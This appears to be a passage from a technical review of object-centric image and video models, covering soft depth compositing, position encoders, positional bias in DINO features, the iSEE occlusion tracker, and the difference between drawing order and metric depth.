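Nearness is a scaled inverse of depth, and γ controls how sharp the ordering is. If we use the alphas of A and B as coverage and ignore the background's tiny weight, the example pixel is 0.71 when A and B are equally near. It rises to 0.81 when A's nearness exceeds B's by γ, and falls to 0.59 when B's exceeds A's by γ. The value now changes smoothly with depth, and even a hidden surface receives a gradient.

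Yuan and colleagues observe that the depth values a model infers for different objects are usually close together, so with soft ordering the nearer object stays partly see-through and overlaps show artefacts. They suggest sharpening the ordering gradually during training.

In 2026, Daniel and colleagues still use a soft rule for their latent particles, which treats semi-transparent objects differently from painting. Each particle's share of a pixel is its alpha times sigmoid(−depth), divided by the total over all particles. If B is far enough in front, A's share drops to zero and the pixel becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, whereas painting gives 0.58. The background shows through B where A should. The two rules agree for fully opaque objects.

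### Working back from picture to code

An encoder has to recover the latents from a picture. In the 2020 model it does so in a fixed order, with the distribution

Q(z_bg | x) × Πⱼ Q(θⱼ | x) Q(dⱼ | θⱼ, x) Q(zⱼ | θⱼ, x) × Q(y | all positions, depths and appearances).

One convolutional network takes the whole picture as input and outputs a map of probabilities for each object's position. A second network estimates each object's depth and appearance given that position. Finally, the model computes the scene code from the results for all the objects.

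For some datasets, the second network sees only a crop around the object. To keep this step differentiable, the model averages the crops at every pixel, weighted by the position map. This reverses the placement step. A centred crop gives the appearance network little evidence of where the object was in the picture, so it should help keep position out of the appearance code. Anciukevičius and colleagues found that cropping helped greatly on flat shapes, made no difference on polygons and hurt convergence on rendered 3D scenes, but they had no explanation for why the results varied.

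Training has two stages. For the first 490 epochs, the model has no scene code y. Each object's position has a uniform prior, and its appearance and depth have standard normal priors, independent of the other objects. In the last ten epochs, the networks around y learn to reproduce the positions, depths and appearances that the encoder has already learned to infer. The scene code therefore does not contribute to separating the three variables and only learns which combinations are plausible.

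#### Why the position penalty had to change

Because the canvas leaves some room around the object, the model could keep θ at the centre of the picture and show a ball further left by drawing it at the left edge of its canvas. The appearance code would then encode the ball's position, and the variable named "position" would be useless.

The usual KL penalty does not prevent this. It compares each picture's position map with a uniform prior, so certainty about one pixel out of 9,216 adds a penalty of ln 9,216, or about 9.1, per object. The penalty is the same whether the chosen pixel varies between pictures or is always the centre, so it does not encourage the model to make position informative.

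Anciukevičius and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on the average of the position maps over all objects and pictures. The penalty is the sum, over pixels, of the absolute difference between this average and a uniform map. If θ never leaves the centre, the average has all its weight on one pixel and the sum is just under 2, the largest value possible. If the objects are spread evenly over positions in the pictures and θ follows them, the sum is 0, no matter how certain each individual position is.

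The remedy assumes that objects appear all over the picture. In the dataset of overlapping polygons, though, every centre lies within five pixels of the middle of a 64 by 64 picture. Correct positions would cover about 121 of the 4,096 pixels and score 1.94, where lower is better, against 2.00 for a position that never changes. A model could lower its score by scattering the values of θ and shifting each polygon inside its canvas to compensate, which is the fault the term should prevent. The published scores would not reveal this fault, because they measure outlines, drawing order and image quality in the finished picture, and none compares θ with an object's true centre.

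### What it learned from synthetic scenes

Anciukevičius and colleagues trained separate models on several datasets of 100,000 synthetic pictures each. Three are variants of CLEVR, with cubes, cylinders and spheres on a grey ground. CLEVR-3 has two or three objects with a fair amount of overlap, CLEVR-5 has three to five slightly smaller objects with less overlap, and the third is a version of CLEVR-5 with six levels of background brightness. Multi-dSprites pictures show two to four flat shapes, such as hearts and squares, and overlapping-polygons pictures show two coloured polygons on black.

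The table gives two kinds of score. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that a predicted and a true mask share, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is perfect. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a pretrained network's internal activations differ between a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, so lower is better. A dash marks an unreported score.

| Dataset | IoU, visible parts | IoU, full outlines | FID, factored model | FID, ordinary VAE |
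|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-3 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 49.6 | 138.1 |
| CLEVR-5 | 0.78 | 0.79 | – | – |
| CLEVR-5, varying background | 0.64 | 0.65 | 83.1 | 221.9 |
| Overlapping polygons | 0.83 | 0.90 | 75.9 | 81.1 |
| multi-dSprites | – | – | 66.7 | 89.6 |

The polygons are the best evidence that the model fills in hidden parts, since nearly all of those pictures contain an overlap and the full outlines still score 0.90. The visible parts score lower because they also depend on depth. When the model gets the order of two polygons wrong, as it does for 13% of overlapping pairs, it assigns the overlap to the wrong polygon even if both outlines are correct. The CLEVR scores for full outlines are harder to interpret because they count visible and hidden pixels together. A model could score well on mostly visible objects while guessing the hidden parts badly.

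The drop on CLEVR-5 from 0.79 to 0.65 is worrying because the second version differs mainly in the brightness of a plain grey background, and photographs vary far more than that.

The comparison VAE had a similar but wider and deeper architecture, with the same total number of latents. The factored model had better FID scores on all four datasets where both have scores, by a wide margin on CLEVR and narrowly on the polygons. Its scores probably understate what the design can do, because training stopped at 500 epochs for lack of time and image quality keeps improving until at least 2,000. The division into objects settled within the first few epochs. FID measures only whether the images look right as a set, so it can't show that each variable controls the property it is meant to.

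To find out what the scene code contributes, Anciukevičius and colleagues removed it and drew every object independently. FID worsened from 49.6 to 66.1 on CLEVR-3 and from 83.1 to 92.9 on CLEVR-5 with varying background, and objects in the samples ran into each other. Both scores are still less than half those of the VAE, so most of the advantage comes from handling objects one by one. The quality of single objects got worse on CLEVR-3 (87.8 to 98.3) but better on CLEVR-5 (77.2 to 66.6).

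Reconstruction error also varied little between runs. Over five random seeds, the mean squared error on CLEVR-3 was 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 10⁻⁴. This suggests that training is stable, but Locatello and colleagues found that reconstruction error does not reliably track disentanglement, and there is no comparable figure for how consistently the variables separate.

### Changing only position or only appearance

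Anciukevičius and colleagues checked the separation most directly by encoding two pictures and interpolating linearly between their codes in three ways. They could do this because the scene code has one group of entries for the positions and another for everything else.

When they held the positions fixed and varied the appearances, the objects changed colour and shape but stayed still, and the background did not change. If the appearance code had been moving objects inside their canvases, some objects should have drifted. When they held the appearances fixed and varied the positions, the objects moved without visible artefacts, although the model allows position to influence appearance. The scenes also remained plausible when they varied both together.

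These are good signs, but there are only a few examples of each kind and no measurements, so a drift of one or two pixels would be easy to miss. The test also covers only the path from code to picture. A model could pass it even if the encoder stored position in the appearance code in a form the decoder ignores, as Brady and colleagues saw happen between slots.

### Where the design runs out

The designer has to know how many objects a picture can contain. Anciukevičius and colleagues gave each model as many object codes as the largest number of objects in its dataset, from two for the polygons to five for CLEVR-5. If a scene had a sixth object, the CLEVR-5 model would have to merge two objects, leave one out or render one as part of the background. When a scene has fewer objects than codes, the model makes the objects from the spare codes transparent or places them out of view. Those codes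 still contain a position, a depth and an appearance, so anyone reading them has to check the masks first to see which codes describe objects in the scene.

Dittadi and Winther's model has an explicit object count, which its encoder finds by counting peaks in its location map. Daniel and colleagues start with many particles, one for each patch of the picture, and a penalty on the sum of squared transparencies switches most of them off. This removes the need for an object count, but the model may use several particles for one object.

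The 2020 model has no variable for size either. The compositor can shift a canvas but not scale it, so the appearance code has to record how large an object looks. Moving a cube from the back of a CLEVR scene to the front therefore requires changing its appearance code as well, or the cube will look too small. In a perspective view, apparent size is related to position, so a probe could partly predict an object's position from its appearance code even if training had gone perfectly.

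Latent particles have size variables that separate size from appearance but do not connect it to distance. Henderson and Lampert (2020), in *Unsupervised object-centric video generation and decomposition in 3D*, connect the two by placing solid objects in a three-dimensional scene and rendering them from the camera's viewpoint, so perspective follows from the geometry. However, the model trains on video and needs the camera's movements as an input.

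The paper notes that earlier models built from flat, layered objects had only handled fairly simple datasets in which colour clearly distinguishes the objects. Its comparison with SCALOR, a video model of that kind, supports this. On simulated rooms with plainly coloured objects, SCALOR divided single frames better than the paper's 3D model, scoring 0.78 against 0.65 on a measure of overlap with the true objects. On simulated traffic, where colour is a poor guide, the 3D model scored 0.64 against SCALOR's 0.38, though it sometimes split a car in two.

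The 2020 model also had trouble with sharp shapes such as hearts until its designers added the crop and extra connections in its networks. With a varying background, some generated objects came out half transparent, because nothing forces the soft masks back to 0 or 1 after training. Anciukevičius and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss to fix this.

The model was trained only on synthetic images, and the same approach needed substantial changes before it worked on real ones. Daniel and colleagues keep independently decoded objects, explicit positions and a fixed compositor in their latent particle model, but for real robot footage they add a second reconstruction error, computed on the features of a pretrained network, to the pixel error. Their model still depends on videos with little camera movement and recurring kinds of scene, such as robotics and video games, and does not yet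 work on general video.

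## Finding an object's position and keeping it out of the appearance code

The 2020 model of Anciukevičius and colleagues locates an object by outputting a probability for every pixel. Most other encoders output a position as two continuous numbers. Some predict a window and crop the image to it, and others take the average location weighted by a heatmap. Slot models can use the average location of the patches a slot attends to. These methods fail in different ways, and none is enough to keep position out of the appearance code.

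### Cropping to a predicted window

The encoder in Attend, Infer, Repeat predicts the centre and scale of a window, and a fixed resampling step copies whatever lies inside it. In the horizontal direction, the step is

x = s·u + t,

where t is the window's centre, s is its scale, and u runs from −1 at the left edge of the crop to 1 at the right edge. With t = 0.4 and s = 0.25, the crop covers the image from 0.15 to 0.65. Most of the points x fall between pixels, so the step blends the nearest ones. Along a single row, a point at pixel position 7.3 gets 0.7 times pixel 7 plus 0.3 times pixel 8.

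The blending lets gradient descent train the window, but only over short distances. If the point at 7.3 moves slightly to the right, its value changes in proportion to the difference between pixels 8 and 7. On a plain background that difference is zero, so a window that starts there gets no signal about which way to move. The decoder has a similar problem when it pastes an object in the wrong place. Shifting the object by one pixel replaces one error with another of the same size, whereas fading it out reduces the error, so training tends to make the object disappear. The model gets stuck in this local minimum when its early windows miss the objects.

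SPACE, a model from 2020, is more likely to find each object because it gives every cell of a grid its own window, so that some window always starts near the object. However, neighbouring cells can propose the same object, or parts of it. On video, models of this family make their proposals first and then match them between frames, which Daniel and colleagues say limits them on complex or real footage.

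### Keypoints from heatmaps

Deep Latent Particles, the representation behind Latent Particle World Models, starts from keypoints. The encoder divides the picture into patches, typically 8 or 16 pixels wide, and a small convolutional network computes a heatmap for each patch. A softmax turns the heatmap into weights H that sum to one, and the keypoint is their weighted mean:

μₓ = Σ x·H(x, y) and σₓ² = Σ (x − μₓ)²·H(x, y),

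with the same formulas for y. This operation is a spatial softmax. Unlike the location of the highest peak, the mean changes smoothly with the heatmap, so gradients can pass through it.

The mean is a sensible position only if the heatmap has one peak. With half the weight at 0.2 and half at 0.8, μₓ is 0.5, where there may be nothing. Computing a separate keypoint for each patch keeps such errors smaller than a patch, and the spread (0.3 in this example) helps detect them. Sharp peaks usually occur on objects, corners or edges, and broad ones on background. During training, the decoder therefore draws only the particles whose positions have the lowest variance.

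A keypoint may land on an object's corner rather than its centre, so a second network takes a larger crop around each keypoint and predicts an offset. The particle's position is the keypoint's position plus this offset. For example, a keypoint at 0.30 with an offset of 0.05 gives a position of 0.35. Without the correction, a keypoint that jumped from one corner of a block to another between frames would make the block appear to move. The second network also predicts the particle's size, and a third network then encodes its appearance from a crop with the corrected position and predicted size.

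Centring this crop, like those in the 2020 model, should help keep position out of the appearance code. The current version weakens this protection somewhat, because an attention layer compares all the particles and adds a correction to each one's appearance features. Daniel and colleagues say this improves performance, but it can also let information about the rest of the scene, possibly including positions, into the appearance code.

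Particles typically fail by not lining up with objects. Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) report in *iSEE* that DDLP, the 2024 video version of the method, sometimes has two objects share one particle or splits a large object over several. To read off a large object's position, one would first have to find which particles belong to it. Particles also have no fixed identity, so the fifth particle in one frame or view may describe a different object from the fifth in the next. Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024) therefore had to use a network that ignores particle order in *EC-Diffuser*, where they trained controllers for simulated robot arms on particles from several cameras.

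DDLP restores identity by tracking particles from frame to frame, so it has to encode the frames one after another. Latent Particle World Models keeps every particle in every frame and lets each one move only within a region around the patch it came from. Each particle therefore always belongs to the same part of the picture, but a ball that rolls across the whole frame has to pass from one particle to another. A moving camera has the same effect on every object, which may be one reason the model works best when the camera moves little.

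### The weighted mean of attention

Slot attention can produce a position without any extra network. For each patch, the slots compete for shares that sum to one. Each slot then rescales its own shares so that they sum to one over all patches, and uses them as weights aₙ for averaging the patches' features. Invariant Slot Attention (ISA), a method from 2023, applies the same weights to the patches' coordinates xₙ:

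p = Σ aₙxₙ and s = √( Σ aₙ(xₙ − p)² ).

The slot's position p is the mean of the coordinates and its scale s is their standard deviation. ISA recomputes both at every round of attention.

Suppose an object covers three patches at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its position is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.40. The variance is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02, so its scale is 0.14. If another object then hides the last patch, the remaining weights rescale to 1/3 and 2/3, the position becomes 0.33 and the scale becomes 0.09. The computed position shifts left and the computed scale falls by a third, although the object has neither moved nor shrunk. The formula gives the centre and spread of the visible part, which match those of the object only when the whole object is in view and the slot attends to nothing else.

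Full occlusion instead damages the slot's record of the object's appearance. Say the slot's shares of the three patches are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 while the object is visible, and fall to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 once something covers it. After rescaling, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 in both cases. The position stays at 0.40, but the slot now averages the features of whatever is in front, at full strength, and overwrites its record of the hidden object. Rescaling also hides the drop in the shares, which was the evidence that the object had been covered.

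### Describing an object in its own coordinates

ISA uses position and scale to describe each patch relative to the object. The relative coordinate is

uₙ = (xₙ − p) / (5s),

so the three patches in the example are at −0.28, 0 and 0.28. If the object moves 0.3 to the right, its patches are at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, p rises to 0.70, and the relative coordinates stay the same. They also stay the same if the object shrinks to half its size. A decoder that receives uₙ and an appearance vector can therefore draw the object correctly anywhere in the picture from one unchanging vector.

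Partial occlusion also disturbs this frame. With p = 0.33 and s = 0.09, the coordinate of the object's middle patch changes from 0 to 0.14, so the appearance vector has to encode an object that seems to have shifted within its own frame.

Relative coordinates remove the need to store position in the appearance vector, but position can still end up there. The vector is an average of patch features, so if those features contain position, the average will too. The reconstruction error doesn't penalise this extra information if the decoder ignores it. The decoder may even need it. If the model reconstructs pretrained features that depend on where a patch is, a decoder that receives only relative coordinates has to get the absolute position from another source, most obviously the appearance vector.

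Paudel and colleagues raise this objection to STAITUS, a 2026 video model that uses ISA's frames to divide each slot into appearance, position and scale. STAITUS takes DINO features as input, and these carry position, so Paudel and colleagues conclude that its appearance part cannot be free of position. They did not test this by probing STAITUS.

### Position inside pretrained features

DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 are vision transformers trained without labels on very large image collections. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly uses attention to update each patch's vector with information from the others. Attention alone doesn't account for the patches' order, so designers add a positional encoding. DINOv2 adds a learned vector for each patch's location to that patch's vector before the first layer. DINOv3 uses rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that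 attention compares at every layer, so that position affects each comparison only through the offset between the two patches.

In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about position remains in the output by training linear probes to predict a patch's coordinates from its features. On ordinary photographs, a probe could succeed by using content, since the sky is usually at the top, so they used 100 microscope images of materials with no preferred direction. They fitted each probe on about 2.5% of the patches and tested it on the rest. In the table, a score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative scores are worse than that guess.

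| Network | Training | Microscope images | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | no labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2, small | no labels | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder | no labels | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DINO, small | no labels | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| CLIP | image captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Image classifier | class labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |

DINOv3 has the highest score even though its position encoding is relative. To see how this can happen, Pawlowsky and colleagues gave a single attention layer a fixed grid of random vectors and trained it to output each vector's coordinates. The layer succeeded with rotary encoding, as it did with encodings that label each location directly. In DINOv3, the positional signal grows from layer to layer, presumably because every layer applies the encoding.

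A few output channels are almost pure ramps, with values that rise from left to right or from the centre outwards whatever the image shows. Deleting the four worst channels of DINOv2 lowers its score only from 0.86 to 0.84, so the rest of the signal must be spread across many other channels.

These scores do not measure how much position affects a model that uses the features. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Lin, Qin and colleagues fed white noise to each network and kept the leading feature directions that formed smooth patterns across the image. The noise has no spatial structure, so the patterns must have come from the network. In the base-size DINOv2, these directions make up 8% of the total but account for 53% of the variance on natural photographs. In DINOv3, 2% of the directions account for 65%. These patterns will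 strongly influence any method that compares patches by overall similarity, as slot attention and clustering do.

Lin and colleagues traced the strength of the patterns to the part of the training objective that trains the network to predict the features of masked patches. They trained two small transformers on the same data in the same order, and only the one with this patch-level loss kept strong patterns up to its last layer. The original DINO lacks that loss and has only faint patterns, yet the linear probe still predicts position from its features with a score of 0.66, so position can be easy to read without dominating the features.

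### Three ways to take it out

The first remedy is to subtract it. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026), in *INSID3*, pass one noise image through the network and use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which its patch features vary. With these directions as the columns of a matrix B, they replace each feature vector f by

f̃ = f − BBᵀf.

Suppose the positional direction is b = (0.6, 0.8) and a patch's feature is f = (2, 1). The component of f along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and subtracting 2b from f leaves (0.8, −0.6). If moving the patch adds any multiple of b to f, removing the component along b still leaves (0.8, −0.6).

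They tested this on matching points between different images, such as the same ear on two cats. For base-size DINOv3, the share of points matched within the loosest tolerance rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. For DINOv2 it rose only from 66.8% to 67.1%, so Cuttano and colleagues conclude that DINOv2 has a much weaker positional bias. The probe scores above 0.8 are compatible with that conclusion, because a probe can detect a signal too weak to change which patches look most alike. Lin and colleagues' results for DINOv2 are harder to reconcile with it. Part of the difference may come from the features, because Lin and colleagues mainly studied the key vectors inside the last attention layer.

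It is also unclear how many directions to remove. Cuttano and colleagues remove 500 of the 1,024 in the large DINOv3. Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lens*, a search tool for satellite images, remove 64 of the 384 in the small one. Lin and colleagues scale down only 13 directions in the base model, which raises its success at finding the main object in a photograph from 42.5% to 68.1%. Scaling down the first 64 instead gave 62.2%, so the extra directions must have carried content. Cuttano and colleagues show that their shortened features still match points better than the originals, but acknowledge that this does not establish that all the positional bias is gone.

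Better performance after such a correction does not prove that position caused the problem either. Lin and colleagues added DINOv3's noise pattern to the features of the original DINO, and its object discovery dropped to DINOv3's level. It dropped as far when they shuffled the pattern across patches, which destroys any relation to position, so the damage came from the share of variance the pattern took up. Their own correction only shrinks the directions, and a linear probe could scale them back up. The method therefore helps when comparing features for similarity, but it does not keep position from leaking into the appearance code.

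For the second remedy, Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the encoding with ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two patches in proportion to the distance between them. They measured distance as if the image's opposite edges were joined, so that no patch is nearer an edge than any other. They then fine-tuned the network to reproduce its original features. The probe score on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for DINOv2 and from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3. On close-up photographs of textures, some position information remained, with scores of 0.26 and 0.17.

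The most direct remedy is to remove the positional encoding. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues warn that removing it from a trained DINOv3 degrades the features, because the network learned to rely on it. Pawlowsky and colleagues avoid this problem by fine-tuning DINOv2 after the removal, again with its original features as the target. On ADE20k, a standard test of labelling every pixel, linear classifiers on the original, the ALiBi version and the version without any encoding all scored between 0.235 and 0.240.

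Those scores leave out a weakness with large objects. When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged a photograph of a dog from 518 to 1,246 pixels, the original DINOv2 still gave the patches of the dog's head similar features. The ALiBi version's features shifted towards local colour and texture, and those of the version without an encoding shifted further. A patch from the middle of a large, plain surface contains little information about which object it belongs to, so knowing its neighbours helps. For a similar reason, Cuttano and colleagues keep the original features when grouping patches within one image.

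### iSEE: a slot in two streams

Paudel and colleagues built iSEE to keep track of objects in video while they are hidden. It extends SlotContrast, a model that carries each slot from frame to frame, and it uses the version of DINOv2 without a positional encoding. Each slot has 64 numbers, 60 for appearance and 4 for position. iSEE updates the appearance numbers from the image features and the position numbers from a fixed grid that holds only the coordinates of the patches.

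iSEE computes a patch's attention score by adding how well its features match the slot's appearance and how well its location matches the slot's position. The decoder computes the object's centre and scale from the four position numbers and then works in relative coordinates, as ISA does. Unlike ISA, iSEE carries position from frame to frame as a memory, so it does not have to work out the position from only what is visible in the current frame.

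SlotContrast also has a contrastive loss, which makes each slot resemble its own previous state more than any other slot in the batch. iSEE applies this loss only to appearance. When Paudel and colleagues applied it to the whole slot, the score of a probe reading position from the position stream fell from 0.94 to 0.69. The loss rewards slots for staying the same over time and differing from one another, but an object can move, and objects in different videos can be in the same place, so the loss discourages slots from encoding position accurately.

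#### Detecting that an object is hidden

iSEE detects occlusion from the slot's shares before they are rescaled, because rescaling erases the evidence. It takes the highest average share over a three-by-three block of patches near the slot's last location and divides it by this measure's highest earlier value in the clip. If the ratio falls below 0.5, the slot goes on hold. For example, if the earlier maximum was 0.8, a drop to 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.375 and starts a hold. The measure has to be local because a hidden object's slot often moves onto a neighbouring object and keeps a high share there.

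The object may reappear anywhere, so iSEE uses a different measure to end the hold. It finds the slot's four largest shares anywhere in the frame and ends the hold when their average exceeds 0.9 of its earlier maximum. The gap between the two thresholds keeps a brief glimpse of the object from ending the hold. The test has no learned parameters.

During a hold, the 60 appearance numbers stay frozen while the position keeps changing. A small network, the walker, starts from the patch where the object was last seen and follows the content there from frame to frame by matching appearance. It adds that movement to the object's last position. If a cone drops over a ball and slides away, the walker follows the cone. The walker's only training target is the slot's position reading just after the object reappears, so it needs no labels.

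#### What the split contributes

The main tests use LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which cones cover a small target and sometimes carry it away. "Same-slot return" is the percentage of occlusions after which the target returns to the slot that held it before. "Hidden position" measures how often a box at the predicted position overlaps the target's true box while the target is out of sight. Each row adds one component to the row above.

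| Model, camera fixed | Same-slot return | Hidden position |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 32.2 | 6.6 |
| + occlusion test | 77.6 | 19.6 |
| + separate streams | 71.0 | 6.9 |
| + features without positional encoding | 82.0 | 30.1 |
| + walker (full iSEE) | 86.3 | 80.9 |

Splitting the slot on ordinary DINOv2 features made both scores worse. Paudel and colleagues attribute this to the position information in those features. A plausible mechanism is that the decoder has to reconstruct features that vary with absolute position but can place objects only in relative coordinates, so the appearance stream has to supply the absolute position. That stream is frozen during an occlusion, so any position information it contains is not updated.

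The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. The drop from 77.6% to 71.0% is 12 of 183 occlusions, and the ablation does not test the new features with an unsplit slot, so it does not show how much of the later gain comes from the features alone. Changing the features had a much larger effect on position, raising the score from 20.3 to 69.0 when Paudel and colleagues scored all frames of the clips, including those where the object is visible.

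#### Hidden positions and moving cameras

The next table divides the hidden frames by what happens to the target. RAM is a tracker trained with boxes, identities and visibility labels. "Last seen" leaves iSEE's slot at its last visible position.

| Camera and state of target | RAM | iSEE | Last seen | SlotContrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, behind an object | 73.8 | 80.5 | 57.8 | 8.6 |
| Fixed, under a cone | 86.7 | 84.2 | 56.8 | 4.3 |
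| Fixed, carried by a cone | 81.0 | 78.7 | 41.9 | 3.5 |
| Moving, behind an object | 83.2 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 3.1 |
| Moving, under a cone | 87.4 | 51.6 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| Moving, carried by a cone | 81.1 | 46.3 | 13.6 | 1.2 |

With a fixed camera, iSEE comes close to the supervised tracker and beats it on targets behind other objects. However, the scoring is lenient, averaging over overlap thresholds from 0.10 to 0.30, because iSEE's boxes come from a coarse 37-by-37 grid of patches and stricter thresholds would mostly measure the grid's coarseness. Paudel and colleagues also scored only 50 of the 550 fixed-camera occlusions in which the target barely moved. This is reasonable for a test of tracking, but it makes iSEE's advantage over "last seen" larger than on a typical clip.

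When the camera moves, iSEE loses 26 to 33 points, while RAM loses none. For targets behind other objects, iSEE is then only three points better than leaving the position unchanged. Paudel and colleagues say the problem starts in the encoder, which separates objects less well under a moving camera and returns fewer of them to their slots. On KITTI, a dataset of real driving video, iSEE returned a car to its slot after 48.4% of occlusions, compared with 29.0% for SlotContrast and 87.1% for RAM. The sample had fewer than 40 occlusions.

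Some failures come from the slots themselves. A held slot can attach to a similar object before its own object reappears, and a slot that was on the wrong object when the occlusion began cannot recover the right one. The walker can also drift away from a stationary target.

#### Using the position stream, and what stays in appearance

The four position numbers can be used to control where a model predicts objects will move, as well as to track them. Paudel and colleagues trained a network to predict future slots from the current ones and each slot's change in position. They then searched for position changes that would arrange the objects in a video into a star. Over 20 clips, the predicted objects' average distance from their goals fell from 25.1 to 5.2 pixels, in frames 128 pixels wide. The objects moved only in the model's predictions.

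The appearance stream is less well separated. Paudel and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to predict how far an object was from its own average position, using MOVi-C, a dataset of rendered videos in which scanned objects fall in front of photographic backgrounds.

| Code | Numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features | 384 | 0.833 |
| DINOv2 features without positional encoding | 384 | 0.552 |
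| SlotContrast slot | 64 | 0.597 |
| iSEE appearance stream | 60 | 0.525 |
| iSEE position stream | 4 | 0.727 |

The position stream carries more information about position than any other slot code, in only four numbers. But the appearance stream still scores 0.525 on position, not far below SlotContrast's undivided slot. Paudel and colleagues attribute this to the stream's input features, which score 0.552 without any positional encoding. A network without positional encoding can still infer position from content, such as the background visible around an object's edges or the object's apparent size as it falls. Removing the encoding cannot remove these cues because they are in the video itself.

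## What the depth variable records: drawing order or distance

A variable named "depth" can stand for any of three properties of an object. Drawing order determines which object covers which. Apparent size is the number of pixels the object spans. Metric depth is the object's distance from the camera, in metres or another unit that stays the same across the scene. A model can learn the first two and have no information about the third.

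A pinhole camera, which lets all light in through a single point, shows why. An object of height S at distance Z spans

s = f·S / Z

pixels, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. With f = 500, an object 1 m tall at 5 m spans 500 × 1/5 = 100 pixels. An object 2 m tall at 10 m spans 500 × 2/10 = 100 pixels as well. Doubling every length in the scene, including the camera's height above the floor, leaves the whole picture unchanged, so one picture can never fix the unit.

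### Why single pictures teach only the order

In the 2020 model of Anciukevičius and colleagues, the compositor uses depths only to sort the objects before painting them. If the disc has depth 0.2 and the square 0.6, changing the depths to 0.1 and 0.9 doesn't change the picture. The soft sorting used in training responds to the gap between depths, but that gap reflects only how opaque the overlap has to look. An opaque disc needs a wide gap whether the square is ten centimetres or ten metres behind it.

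When objects do not overlap, even their order does not affect the picture. If the disc covers part of the square and a green triangle stands apart from both, three of the six possible orders give the correct picture.

Anciukevičius and colleagues measured how often their model put pairs of objects in the right order. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pictures | Pairs counted | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
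| CLEVR-3 | overlap of at least 30 pixels | 92% |
| CLEVR-5 | overlap of at least 30 pixels | 74% |
| CLEVR-5, varying background | overlap of at least 30 pixels | 70% |
| Overlapping polygons | overlap of at least 30 pixels | 87% |
| CLEVR-3 | overlap of at least 90 pixels | 94.7% |
| CLEVR-3 | no minimum overlap | 83.3% |

The scores are mostly higher where objects overlap more. Objects overlap less in CLEVR-5 than in CLEVR-3, so the model has less evidence to learn from. On CLEVR-5 with a varying background, it gets three in ten pairs wrong, even though the test counts only pairs whose order can be determined from the image.

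Anciukevičius and colleagues present 83.3% as the accuracy for objects that do not overlap, but their graph plots accuracy for pairs that overlap by at least a given number of pixels. A minimum of zero would include every pair, even those that overlap heavily. If the 83.3% was measured this way, the accuracy for pairs that do not overlap must be lower.

Accuracy on pairs that overlap by less than 30 pixels is probably still above chance. For it to be only 50%, about 79% of all pairs would have to overlap by 30 pixels or more, which seems too many for these scenes. If the encoder orders separate objects correctly more than half the time, it must be using some cue besides overlap.

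Height in the image is the obvious candidate. If a camera looks out horizontally from 2 m above a flat floor, the base of an object standing on the floor at distance Z appears 500 × 2/Z pixels below the horizon. That is 200 pixels at 5 m and 100 pixels at 10 m, so height distinguishes the two objects that size could not. CLEVR objects also stand on flat ground, so the nearer of two overlapping objects will usually be lower in the image. The encoder could learn this from overlapping pairs and apply it to objects that don't overlap, especially since the network that estimates depth also receives the object's position. Apparent size could help too, but less reliably, because CLEVR objects come in two real sizes.

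Anciukevičius and colleagues did not test these cues. One could move an isolated object down the picture, leave everything else alone and check whether its depth value changes. Another test could use flat shapes stacked in random order, where height carries no information, so accuracy on separate pairs should fall to 50%. A depth value that follows height could mislead anyone who reads the code, because it partly duplicates y and would put a lamp that hangs close to the camera at the back of the room.

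### Composition order

Later particle models use a better name for the corresponding variable. *3D-DLP* (Zhang, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) calls it "composition order" and defines it as the order in which the decoder stitches latent particles together, which determines occlusion locally. The name does not imply a distance in metres, or any relation between objects that do not touch. *VISTA* (2026), a method for making image generators follow prompts such as "B behind A", likewise infers which object is in front from overlap and boundaries in the generator's attention maps, and does not try to recover metric depth.

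Drawing order and distance can disagree. Suppose a long table stretches away from the camera, with a cup on its far end. The cup hides part of the tabletop, so it must be drawn after the table, but the centre of the table is closer to the camera than the cup. *Holistic Order Prediction in Natural Scenes* (2025) therefore scores occlusion order and depth order separately. In its experiments, one change to the network's inputs improved the predicted occlusion order but not the depth order.

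### Distance from a moving camera

A moving camera provides some of the distance information that a single picture lacks. If the camera slides 0.5 m sideways, an object at distance Z shifts by 500 × 0.5/Z pixels. The object at 5 m shifts by 50 pixels and the one at 10 m by 25, so their shifts distinguish the two objects that looked equally tall. If the camera's movement is unknown, the video gives only relative distances, because doubling every length in the scene along with that movement produces the same video.

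Henderson and Lampert give their model the camera's movements for this reason. The model fills the space in front of the camera with a three-dimensional grid of candidate objects. Each candidate has a presence indicator, an offset from the centre of its grid cell, a rotation, and an appearance code that a decoder turns into a coloured solid. The background is a large shell around the camera, which another decoder bends and colours to fit the surroundings. A fixed program then renders the objects and background from each camera position, and training compares the result with the video. A static object placed at the wrong distance shifts by the wrong number of pixels between frames, which raises the error.

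This model needs no variable for drawing order, because the renderer sorts objects by how far their centres are from the camera. In the table and cup example, the renderer would paint the table over the cup.

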